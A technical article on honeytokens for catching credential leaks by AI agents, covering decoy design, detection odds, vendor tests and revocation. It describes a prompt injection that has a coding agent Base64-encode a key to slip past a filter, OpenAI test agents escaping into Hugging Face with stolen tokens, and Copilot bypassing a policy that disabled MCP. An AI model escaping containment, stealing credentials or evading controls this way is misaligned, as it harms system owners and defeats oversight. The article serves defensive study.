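Honeytokens are decoys with no legitimate use. They can catch a leak that filters on a model's answers and tool calls have missed, because the alert comes from the service where the thief tries the stolen key.

### From creation to alert

Suppose Skylark lets customers create decoy keys. A customer requests one and enters an email address and a note, such as "settings file, forecast repository". Skylark generates a key with the usual prefix, random part and checksum. It records in its database that this key grants no access and should raise an alert. The customer pastes the key into the settings file under a name that no program reads.

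Later, hidden instructions on a web page make the customer's coding agent read the file, convert the decoy to Base64 and send it to an attacker's server. A filter that searches for `skylark_live_` lets the message through. Skylark recognizes the key only in its original 41-character form, so the attacker has to decode it before trying it. When the attacker tries it, Skylark refuses the request and emails the customer the time, the sender's network address and the note. The same would happen if the agent had reversed the key or split it across ten messages. Skylark sends no alert if the attacker never tries the key or tries it with a character missing.

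The note shows which copy leaked only if each decoy is in a single place. Tracebit, which sells decoys for cloud systems, gives each run of a GitHub automated build job its own decoy credentials, so an alert identifies the repository, the job and the run.

### Types of decoy and where to put them

| Decoy | Where to put it | What raises the alert | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key with no permissions | Credentials file, environment variable, build job | Someone tries the key | Silent if a thief copies the key but doesn't try it |
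| Entry in a cloud secret store | Among the real secrets | Someone reads the entry | Legitimate agents may read every secret |
| Web address | Wiki page, memo, settings file | A program requests the address | Link previews and crawlers also request it |
| Document with a remote image | Shared folder | A program opens the document and loads the image | Software that extracts only the text doesn't load the image |
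| Decoy tool server | An agent's configuration file | An agent connects or calls a tool | Ordinary coding agents may do the same |

A cloud key is good bait because a real one could give an intruder access to a company's servers and data. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free tool from Tracebit that plants decoy Amazon keys and SSH keys (used to log in to remote computers) in build jobs. The tool puts them in environment variables and in `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh`, where an intruder would expect to find real keys.

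Decoy tool servers are a newer idea, aimed at agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Thinkst, which also sells decoys, introduces a free version in *One for all the models out there!* Thinkst generates a configuration entry called `cloud-auth-broker`, which the defender adds to a file such as `.claude/mcp.json` or `.cursor/mcp.json`. An agent that connects to the server receives a list of tools that appear to provide credentials for other services. If the agent calls one, Thinkst sends the defender the agent's network address, the name of the tool and the defender's own note about where the file is.

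A confidential memo can also carry a decoy, such as a link to an invented "merger data room" and a password for it. Following the link triggers an alert, even if a model has paraphrased the rest of the memo, but just reading the memo does not. Thinkst calls a similar device a breadcrumb, which is a text file on a shared drive or wiki that describes a decoy service. Agents that find the file tend to investigate.

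Decoys are less useful for detecting leaks through training data. A model may memorize a decoy key from a public repository and suggest it to a developer, whose program then triggers the alert. But thieves and security researchers also search public code for keys and try them, so the alert wouldn't show that a model was involved. An alert is stronger evidence if the key was in a private repository, but a model is unlikely to memorize a key that appears only once in its training data.

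### Alerts on reading and alerts on use

A cloud secret store can record every read, so a decoy in it can raise an alert when it is read, before it is sent anywhere, as the decoys in Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) did. Reads of an ordinary file on a laptop usually aren't recorded, and neither are reads of a context window. If a program has copied the decoy from the store into a log, reading the log triggers no alert.

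An alert on use comes later than an alert on reading, but it works wherever the string has gone. A defender can get both by storing a decoy cloud key in the secret store. One alert fires when somebody reads the key, and another fires when somebody tries to use it.

Thinkst's decoy server can similarly send an alert either as soon as an agent connects or only when the agent calls a tool. Thinkst recommends alerting on connection for organizations that don't use MCP, and alerting on tool calls for those that do, because their agents may connect to every server in the configuration. Thinkst also describes a decoy by Harshad Sadashiv Kadam that sends an alert only when the agent uses what a tool returned.

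In Chauhan and Revankar's experiments, a program searched the model's answers for the honeytokens, which raised no alert when used. They therefore worked more like canary strings in the form of credentials. If the defender registers the same decoys with a real service, a thief who decodes one and tries it still triggers an alert.

### The chance of touching a decoy

Chauhan and Revankar calculate the chance of catching a thief who picks one credential at random. With *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, it is

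P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the miss rate, the probability that the thief takes a decoy and the alarm fails. With two real credentials, eight decoys and a miss rate of 1%, this gives 8/10 × 0.99, or 79%. The researchers' own detector caught a single leaked decoy 99% of the time, though in a small set of scenarios.

Adding decoys makes the thief more likely to pick one, but it doesn't make the alert more reliable once that has happened. For an alert triggered by a decoy's use, β covers failures such as a delayed log or an unread email. If all the alerts go to the address of an employee who has left, every decoy fails at once.

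A thief who tries *n* different credentials touches at least one decoy with probability

1 − C(m, n) / C(m + k, n).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*, so the fraction is the chance that all *n* credentials are real. The table gives the results for two cases, assuming no alarm fails.

| Credentials tried | 2 real, 8 decoys | 20 real, 5 decoys |
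|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 36.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 70.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 94.3% |

Five decoys among twenty real keys will catch a thief that tries every key but will probably miss a careful one. A thief that stops at the first working key is as likely to be caught as one that tries only a single key, because it escapes only if the first key it tries is real.

Both formulas assume that the thief can't tell decoys from real credentials. If the thief recognizes six of the eight decoys, two decoys and two real credentials are left to choose from, and the chance of detection on the first try falls from 80% to 50%. If the thief recognizes all eight, *k* is effectively zero and so is the chance of detection, however many real credentials the thief tries.

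An agent may not need to examine the keys to tell which is real. If the forecast program reads `SKYLARK_API_KEY` and nothing reads `SKYLARK_BACKUP_KEY`, an agent that can see the code can tell that the first key is the real one. Chauhan and Revankar treat clues like this as a mistake in the setup. In their prototype the model sees only decoys, so *m* is zero and the first formula gives 1 − β, whether there is one decoy or eight.

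### Real keys should be recognizable, decoys should not

Scanners need real keys to stand out from other text, but a decoy must not stand out from the real keys around it.

Decoy credentials have to look real, and *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) traces one version of this problem to honeywords, which Juels and Rivest introduced in 2013. A website using honeywords stores several false passwords, say 19, alongside each user's real one, all as hashes. A thief who steals the file and cracks all 20 hashes, but can't tell which password is real, has a 5% chance of picking it. Logging in with a false one raises an alarm. But if the real password is "sunshine2026" and the others are random characters, the thief will guess correctly. Honeywords therefore have to look like passwords that people choose, which are hard to imitate.

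API keys are easier to imitate. Real Skylark keys come from a random generator, so a decoy from the same generator has the same statistical properties, and it can also have the same prefix and checksum format. Both are easy to recognize as Skylark keys, and only Skylark's database shows which one is the decoy.

The conflict returns when someone else needs to tell decoys from real credentials. A company's scanner will report the company's own decoys as leaked secrets, and an issuer that automatically revokes keys found in public may disable them. A special prefix such as `skylark_decoy_` would prevent both problems, but thieves could recognize it too. The company can instead give its scanner a list of hashes of the decoys. It has to protect this list, because a thief who obtained it could check whether a stolen key was a decoy.

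A decoy also has to be registered with the service. If a thief tries an invented key with a correct checksum, Skylark finds no record of it and has nobody to alert. If issuers digitally signed their keys, customers couldn't even make convincing imitations and would have to get decoys from the issuer.

Tracebit warns that AI can process enough data to recognize decoys because they don't match the rest of a system or because nobody has opened them for six months. A defender could have a program open the decoys periodically to keep their last-opened dates recent, but would have to exempt that program from the alerts.

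### Two ways to generate decoys

PHANTOM, which Weinberg presented in May 2026, focuses on the details surrounding a decoy credential, filling in a company's domain, services, database names and cloud region. For an invented payments company, for example, a decoy Amazon key belongs to an account called `payflow_payments_api_deploy`, whereas a simple template might use a generic administrator name.

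Weinberg generated 32 decoys with PHANTOM and 32 from templates, covering eight types of credential and four invented organizations. A "believability score" combined correct format, fit with the organization, statistical properties and "human acceptance". The PHANTOM decoys averaged 0.78 and the template decoys 0.58. The PHANTOM decoys scored much higher on fit (0.71 against 0.40) but only slightly higher on format (0.88 against 0.84).

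These results are weak evidence of whether the decoys would fool anyone. Weinberg reports that human acceptance rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no people took part. A program scored each decoy and counted it as accepted if its total reached 0.65. It also rewarded names from the organization's profile, which PHANTOM inserts, and penalized generic strings such as `example.com`, which the templates contain. The reported totals are also doubtful, because the component scores and weights in the paper give 0.83 and 0.43 instead.

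The format check also uses the wrong length for Amazon keys. PHANTOM puts 17 characters after the `AKIA` prefix, and the scoring program checks for 17, but real keys have 16. A scanner that matches the exact pattern would reject the decoy. PHANTOM also works without contacting any outside service, so Amazon would have no record of the key and could not raise an alert. The defender would have to create the key at Amazon and use PHANTOM only for the text around it.

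Weinberg also wants decoys to get past scanners, and the paper tests this with three simulated scanners. Evading a scanner makes sense if the scanner is looking for fakes. But the malware that spread through npm in 2025 used TruffleHog to find credentials to steal, so a decoy that TruffleHog overlooked would not have caught it.

Chauhan and Revankar generate the characters of the key itself. For each type of credential, their program counts how often each character follows each other character in real examples, adds random noise to the counts and generates new strings from the noisy counts. The noise limits what the decoys can reveal about any one real key, but the researchers point out that it doesn't guarantee that the decoys look real.

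They tested how realistic the decoys were with checks on entropy, character pairs, format and strings of digits, and with a classifier trained to distinguish decoys from real credentials. They do not report the results of these tests. Their reported precision and recall of 100% measure how well their program found decoys in a model's answers, again in a small set of scenarios.

The method seems unnecessary for a Skylark key, because the issuer's own generator produces a perfect match. Counting pairs of characters also produces a valid checksum only by rare chance, so the program has to calculate one separately. The method may be more useful for secrets whose generator the defender doesn't have. It would be a poor source of honeywords, because it captures which letters tend to follow each other but not whole words such as "sunshine".

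### How agents behave around decoys

Agents do try keys they find. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test of their hacking skills and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they used stolen credentials. According to OpenAI's later technical report, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, checked that the accounts had write access and shared the tokens with other agents. An agent that tests every token it finds will also test any decoys among them.

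Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder collected cloud credentials from its systems. Hugging Face noticed the attack through AI-assisted analysis of its security data. An alert from OpenAI's own monitoring led to its investigation on July 19, six days after the break-in ended. OpenAI is now adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, among many other changes.

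Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, developed 15 techniques for defending against AI hacking tools, including honeytokens designed for language models, misleading information that hides real targets, and traps that keep an agent in a loop. Together, the techniques protected all 11 practice machines in the test, but this doesn't show how often the honeytokens alone would have caught an agent. The models of 2025 were also much weaker attackers than today's.

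The largest tests come from Tracebit. In *Webinar*, Brucato (2026) summarizes 951 runs in which ten models attacked an Amazon cloud account that the company had built for the tests. The agents started with few permissions and took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator access. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, a decoy raised an alert before the compromise, a median of eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

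About 4% of the successful attacks came without a warning. That figure depends on how many decoys Tracebit used and how well it placed them, and a company with fewer or worse decoys should expect fewer warnings. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), a post by Tracebit's technical chief, calls eight minutes "an uncomfortably short window" in which to notice, understand and contain an attack.

Tracebit reports that the share of runs ending in full compromise fell from 20% to 3% when it told the attacking agents that deception might be present. This doesn't show that detection improved, because a cautious agent may also avoid the decoys. Defenders don't write an attacker's instructions, but the possibility of decoys may have some of the same effect. Tracebit quotes OpenAI as telling the Black Hat security conference that honeytokens slow an agent down by making it unsure whether a key will work or raise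 an alert.

In October, Tracebit tested whether decoys could hinder attacking agents as well as warn defenders. *Making attacking agents pay* (Tracebit, 2026) covers 773 runs of up to two hours each, using seven models. The normal account already contained decoys that could warn a defender, but nobody was there to respond, and agents achieved at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. Tracebit then added nine kinds of lure, including encrypted files that take a long time to crack and a slow fake service for recovering access. With all nine in place, agents achieved at least one objective in 13 of 70 runs.

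One of the most effective lures was a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys. With this report as the only lure, four of the models succeeded in 2 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 without it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early. The result supports OpenAI's point about uncertainty, but an agent that checks the report's claim could ignore the report.

Tracebit found more capable models harder to deceive. OpenAI's Astra achieved an objective in 8 of 10 runs against all nine lures, although it took 81 minutes on average instead of 9. With ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be about 50% to 95%. Tracebit excluded runs in which a model refused, a provider blocked it or the technology failed. It did not report a detection rate for this test.

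Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports an even higher rate for a decoy that isn't a credential, a fake web service that offers to help visiting agents and asks what they are planning. On the company's internal test networks, agents fell for its decoys "100% of the time", but Thinkst gives neither the number of runs nor the names of the models. It also found that the answers can be unreliable, as when one agent was asked for the fingerprint of its SSH key and invented one.

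Thinkst and Tracebit both sell decoys and tested them on networks they had designed. Their results make it plausible that decoys catch many of today's agents, but researchers who don't sell decoys should repeat the tests on ordinary company systems.

### Text meant to halt an agent

A decoy can also contain text designed to make the model that reads it refuse to continue. Tracebit put such text into a decoy secret, using sensitive biological topics for Western models and politically sensitive ones for Chinese models. Across 152 runs with five models, agents gained administrator access in 57% of runs in an account with no decoys and 5% of runs in an account with the text. Tracebit didn't compare the text with an ordinary decoy, so part of the difference could come from the decoy itself, though the model providers' safety filters visibly stopped some runs. Thinkst, which has offered similar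 decoys, doubts that they will work for long, because real attackers will almost certainly use models without such safeguards. Tracebit has not tested models with their safeguards removed. The text could also halt a company's own agent during legitimate work, so Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the company doesn't use. It is safer to rely on the decoy's alert and treat any halt as an extra benefit.

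### False alarms from legitimate agents

Coding agents weaken the classic argument for honeytokens, that nobody has an innocent reason to touch one, because they read many files to understand a project. If the forecast program fails because its Skylark key has expired, an agent trying to repair it may find the decoy in the settings file and test it, with no attacker involved.

Thinkst demonstrated something similar with GitHub's Copilot in the editor VS Code. An organization's policy had disabled MCP, so Copilot should not have been able to reach the decoy server. It read the configuration file anyway, wrote its own commands to contact the server and listed the server's tools. When the user asked it to call one, it did, which triggered the alert. Thinkst presents this as an advantage because it reveals agents that get around a restriction. The alert is useful for that purpose, but it doesn't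 indicate a leak.

Authorized security tests can also set off decoys. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had agents look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, and the agents repeatedly tried to switch to other credentials. One basic commercial alert system flagged none of their activity, while a more advanced one flagged the repeated attempts. AISI reported no decoys in the exercise, but a decoy among those credentials could have given a clear signal, which would have been a false alarm only in the sense that no attacker was present.

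Neither Thinkst nor Tracebit reports how often decoys raise false alarms in normal work. Alerting when a decoy is used, rather than when it is read, could greatly reduce the number. Suppose a company's developers run 1,000 agent sessions a day on 250 days a year. If one session in 200 reads a decoy key, alerting on reads produces 1,250 false alarms a year. If only one in 100,000 also tries the key, alerting on use produces two or three.

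Tracebit argues that a malicious agent is more likely to list and read every secret, while an agent fixing a fault reads only the one it needs. A decoy in a secret store or a home directory should therefore cause fewer false alarms than one in the settings file of an active project. An organization that plants decoys also needs to exempt its own scanners from alerts if they test keys by logging in, as TruffleHog does.

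Exempting the company's own agents as well would hide the attacks that the decoys are there to catch, because a prompt injection makes these agents act against the company. Telling the agents which credentials are decoys could expose the list, since anything in an agent's instructions can leak. It is better to give each agent session its own decoy and record the session, so that whoever receives the alert can see whether the agent was repairing the forecast program or following instructions from a web page.

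## Confirming, revoking and tracing a detected leak

Whoever receives an alert has to confirm that the string is a real credential, revoke it, find out how it leaked and remove the remaining copies. How much they have to confirm depends on what triggered the alert.

| Alert | What it proves | What it leaves open | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | The text contains a string in a credential's format | Whether the string is real and still works | Test the checksum, then ask the issuer |
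| Known value | This exact secret has reached this text | Whether an outsider has read it | Block the text if there is still time, then replace the secret |
| Decoy used | Somebody had the decoy and tried it | Who it was, and whether they also have real keys | Save the logs and replace the real keys stored beside the decoy |
| Marker recited | The model has seen text containing the marker | Which copy it saw, and whether in training or in its context window | Repeat the request without web search or files |

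Someone's use of a decoy is strong evidence that it leaked, but only weak evidence that the person meant harm. A writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which reports on network attacks, posted decoy Amazon keys on GitHub and received alerts within minutes. One company caused almost all of them. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test with 75 live Amazon keys, which outsiders used 139 times. In 134 of those cases they only checked that a key worked, which both security firms and thieves do.

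### Confirming that the key is real

To check whether a key still works, a scanner sends the issuer a harmless request that succeeds only with a valid key. With an Amazon key, for example, the scanner can look up which account the key belongs to. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, tested keys from the code of about ten million websites this way. Their program looked only at the status code of each reply, so it did not read or store any customer's data.

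Only 1,748 of about 2 million candidate keys for 14 services worked. About 98% of the discarded candidates matched the pattern for 40-character hexadecimal strings, the format that GitHub abandoned in 2021. Telegram's keys have a much more distinctive structure, and 85% of the Telegram candidates worked.

A failed check is less conclusive than a successful one. Alibaba, Razorpay and Twilio probably blocked the researchers' network address during later checks, so a working key could have appeared inactive. A successful check doesn't always show that a key is usable, either. According to GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns*, GitHub marks an Amazon key's identifier as active if it exists, even if the repository doesn't contain the secret needed to use it.

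The check doesn't show what a key gives access to, and the key's owner may not know. The 119 working GitHub tokens in Demir and colleagues' study gave access to 9,720 repositories, 3,496 of them through a single token. One of the tokens belonged to a developer of firmware for radio transmitters in drones and toys. The developer first told the researchers that the token could only read public repositories, then found that it had full access.

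### How a platform notifies the issuer

Suppose Skylark has joined GitHub's partner program and a customer's key appears in a public repository. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, GitHub then sends Skylark a message containing the key, its type, the URL where GitHub found it and the kind of place it was in, such as a commit or a comment. Skylark checks GitHub's digital signature on the message, looks up the key in its database, revokes it and notifies the customer. Without the signature check, anyone could submit strings and perhaps learn from Skylark's response which were real keys.

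The program's terms, which GitHub (2026) put into effect in March, require issuers to check the signature and confirm receipt within 15 seconds. Issuers may use the data only to verify a key, revoke or quarantine it, and notify its owner. They must delete the web address within 30 days of finishing these tasks. A customer whose notice includes the address should save it, because it may be the best clue to how the key leaked.

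GitHub advises issuers to treat every key it reports as public and compromised, but lets them decide whether to revoke it. Vercel revokes such keys automatically and notifies the owner, who can review them in a dashboard. GitLab's *Automatic response* describes a similar system that also uses signed requests.

When GitHub finds a key in a private repository, it alerts the administrators and the person who committed the key, and they have to act themselves. The key's owner also has to act when a key turns up in a model's answer or an agent's tool call, because GitHub doesn't scan those.

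### Automatic revocation and outages

Automatic revocation works at any hour, but it stops every program that depends on the key. According to GitGuardian, companies leave leaked keys in place because revoking them risks outages. The owner may not have a list of all the places that contain the key, which may include build systems, container images and a supplier's settings.

An owner can avoid an outage by creating a second key, moving every program to it and only then revoking the first. The leaked key keeps working in the meantime. That is a reasonable risk if the key leaked into an internal chat, but not if it is in a public repository, where strangers may try it within minutes.

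Amazon quarantines exposed keys by removing their most dangerous permissions, but it doesn't disable them. In a GitLab test with secret detection switched on, reported in ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, the quarantine came 22 seconds after the key was published. In Codatus's test on GitHub, it took between 4.5 and 9 hours. When Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, removed the quarantine from some exposed keys, an attacker used them to start cloud servers and mine cryptocurrency.

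Issuers should immediately revoke any publicly leaked key that can spend money, change data or read private data. For less powerful keys, a quarantine or a short warning period may do less harm. When someone other than the owner reports a GitHub token from a scanning alert, GitHub revokes it but recommends contacting the owner first if possible.

Practice makes revocation less disruptive. In May 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, learned that a contractor had published the agency's credentials in a personal GitHub repository. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the repository had been public for almost six months, and that CISA then needed more than 48 hours to invalidate the Amazon keys and many other secrets. CISA attributes the delay to the complexity of its systems and their connections to partners. It also had no plan for a leak involving GitHub or cloud services,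 so its staff wrote one during the response. Nine earlier automated alerts had gone unanswered, but they may have reached only the contractor, because the scanner normally alerts the account that published the secret.

### Deliberate false reports

An attacker could try to flood this system with invented keys. The issuer can block keys sent to it directly by accepting reports only from trusted partners. However, ASF Tooling points out that the attacker could instead post the keys on a platform such as GitHub, which would forward them as a trusted partner. The platform would then have to ban the users responsible.

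Such a flood should not cause outages, because no customer's program uses the invented keys. To get a customer's key revoked, the attacker would have to submit the real key, and a key that an attacker has should be revoked anyway. This protection depends on the issuer comparing the whole key, because an issuer that matched only a prefix and the last four characters could revoke the wrong customer's key.

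### How long leaked keys work and how soon strangers try them

Most leaked keys that are still valid when a scanner finds them stay valid for years. GitGuardian retested keys that had worked in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and 64% in January 2026. At that yearly rate, half of the remaining keys would still work after almost eight more years. Of the keys found in 2025, 77% still worked, so owners who revoke a key seem to do it mostly in the first year.

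Demir and colleagues took keys that still worked in September 2025 and traced them back through older copies of the public websites where they appeared. The keys had been on the sites for an average of 12 months. This sample leaves out keys that owners had revoked quickly, so the average for all leaked keys is probably shorter.

Warnings prompt some owners to revoke a leaked key, but many only delete it from the page. Two weeks after the researchers began notifying owners, the number of exposed keys had fallen by 50%, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. In the first two weeks, owners revoked more than half of the Amazon keys but only one Telegram key.

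Strangers act much faster. In Codatus's test, the first outsider used a key six minutes after its repository became public, and most first visits came after about eight minutes. Unit 42 had earlier seen an attacker use exposed keys within five minutes. No outsider used the keys that Codatus exposed for only 60 seconds. But 38 of the 139 uses came after Codatus had made the repositories private again, so hiding a repository doesn't make a copied key safe.

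The issuer can sometimes act before attackers do. During an early trial of GitHub's program, a user posted that their cloud provider had warned them less than a minute after they published a key. According to ramimac.me, GitHub also slightly delays its public feed of new activity, which attackers watch, to give its own scanner a head start.

### A key valid for a year and a key valid for an hour

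An issuer can limit the damage in advance by making keys expire. Suppose a Skylark key leaks at a random moment in its lifetime and nobody notices. On average, a key issued for a year remains usable for another six months, and a key issued for an hour for another 30 minutes. The table shows the probability that each still works when a stranger first tries it.

| Time between leak and first attempt | Key valid for a year | Key valid for an hour |
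|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99.999% | 90% |
| 1 day | 99.7% | 0% |
| 30 days | 92% | 0% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |

A key's short lifetime does little against somebody who watches GitHub for new keys. In Tracebit's tests, an agent took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator access. If it starts six minutes after the leak, it needs the key to work for 20 minutes, and a key replaced every hour has that long left in two cases out of three. The access that the agent sets up for itself may also outlast the key. In the Composer leak, tokens that GitHub revoked within seconds of a job ending were still exposed long enough to be dangerous.

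Expiry is very effective against slower routes. Collecting text and training a model on it takes far more than an hour, so a key that expires after an hour will no longer work by the time a model that memorized it can reveal it. Keys in old logs and saved conversations will also have expired.

Issuing a new key every hour, however, often requires a long-lived credential such as a refresh token. If the agent can read that credential, leaking it can be as serious as leaking a yearly key. The software that runs the agent's tools should therefore keep the credential outside the context window.

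Another option is a token that works only with a separate private key. ASF Tooling discusses DPoP, a standard in which the client proves with each request that it has this key. A thief who copies only the token gains no access. ASF Tooling would still scan for such tokens, because the mistake that exposed one may also be exposing other secrets.

### Tracing the leak

Suppose 40 agents share one Skylark key, and someone uses it from an unfamiliar network. The company can't tell which agent leaked the key, and revoking it stops all 40. If each agent has its own key, the company can identify the agent from Skylark's log and revoke its key while the other 39 keep working. Separate keys also make automatic revocation much less disruptive.

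Issuing a separate key for each task narrows the search further. The company records which session received which key. When a key leaks, it reads that session's log to see which files the agent opened and which tool calls it made before the leak. The company needs to store only a hash of each key, so the record doesn't become another source of leaked keys.

The agent is the first possible source to investigate, but its key may also have been in a secret store or a log. Several keys leaking at once would suggest that the leak came from a place that held them all. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a hosted AI platform that detected access involving its secret store and treated the credentials configured there as potentially exposed, although it had no evidence that all of them had been stolen.

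The note attached to a decoy can identify a location in the same way. The software company Atlassian suggests leaving a labelled decoy with an outside supplier to detect breaches there.

The issuer's logs also show whether anyone used a real key before it was revoked. CISA concluded from its logs that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environments, but it still replaced every credential in all the environments the contractor had administered. After revocation, Skylark should keep recording attempts to use the old key, which then works like a honeytoken. In Codatus's test, one operation kept rechecking its collected keys for a day.

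### Removing the remaining copies

Investigators should save a copy of the leaked material before deleting it, as CISA did. They then have to look in many places for other copies. GitGuardian analyzed data that malware had stolen from 6,943 computers and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build outputs and caches.

Copies of a leaked credential can also remain where its owner cannot delete them. Chen and colleagues found 107 repositories whose owners had removed leaked credentials after a warning, but the credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are other users' copies. Deleted keys can also reappear. In Demir and colleagues' study, the number of exposed keys rose from 706 two weeks after the first warnings to 1,019 almost six months later, probably because developers had accidentally published them again.

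A revoked key gives no access, so deleting its copies is less urgent than revoking it. The copies are still worth deleting, because they cause false alarms and because a file that exposed the old key may also expose its replacement.

### Memorized keys and leaked documents

Once a model has memorized a key, nobody can recover every copy of it. People may already have downloaded the weights of an open model, and users of a closed model may have received the key in answers that nobody checked.

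The developer can try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer reproduces particular content. This doesn't affect copies of the old weights, and it is hard to verify. A test can show that the model no longer outputs the key for the prompts tested, but another prompt or further training might bring it back. Carlini and colleagues' experiment with a planted number showed that a model can memorize a secret without outputting it in ordinary use.

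The owner should therefore treat a memorized key as public and replace it. The model may still output the old key, but that key no longer grants access. Replacing the key is also usually far cheaper than retraining the model, and the owner can do it without the developer's help.

A company cannot revoke a leaked document the way it can revoke a password. If a merger memo leaks, the company can change any passwords in it, ask websites to remove copies and bring the announcement forward, but it cannot make the price it planned to offer secret again.
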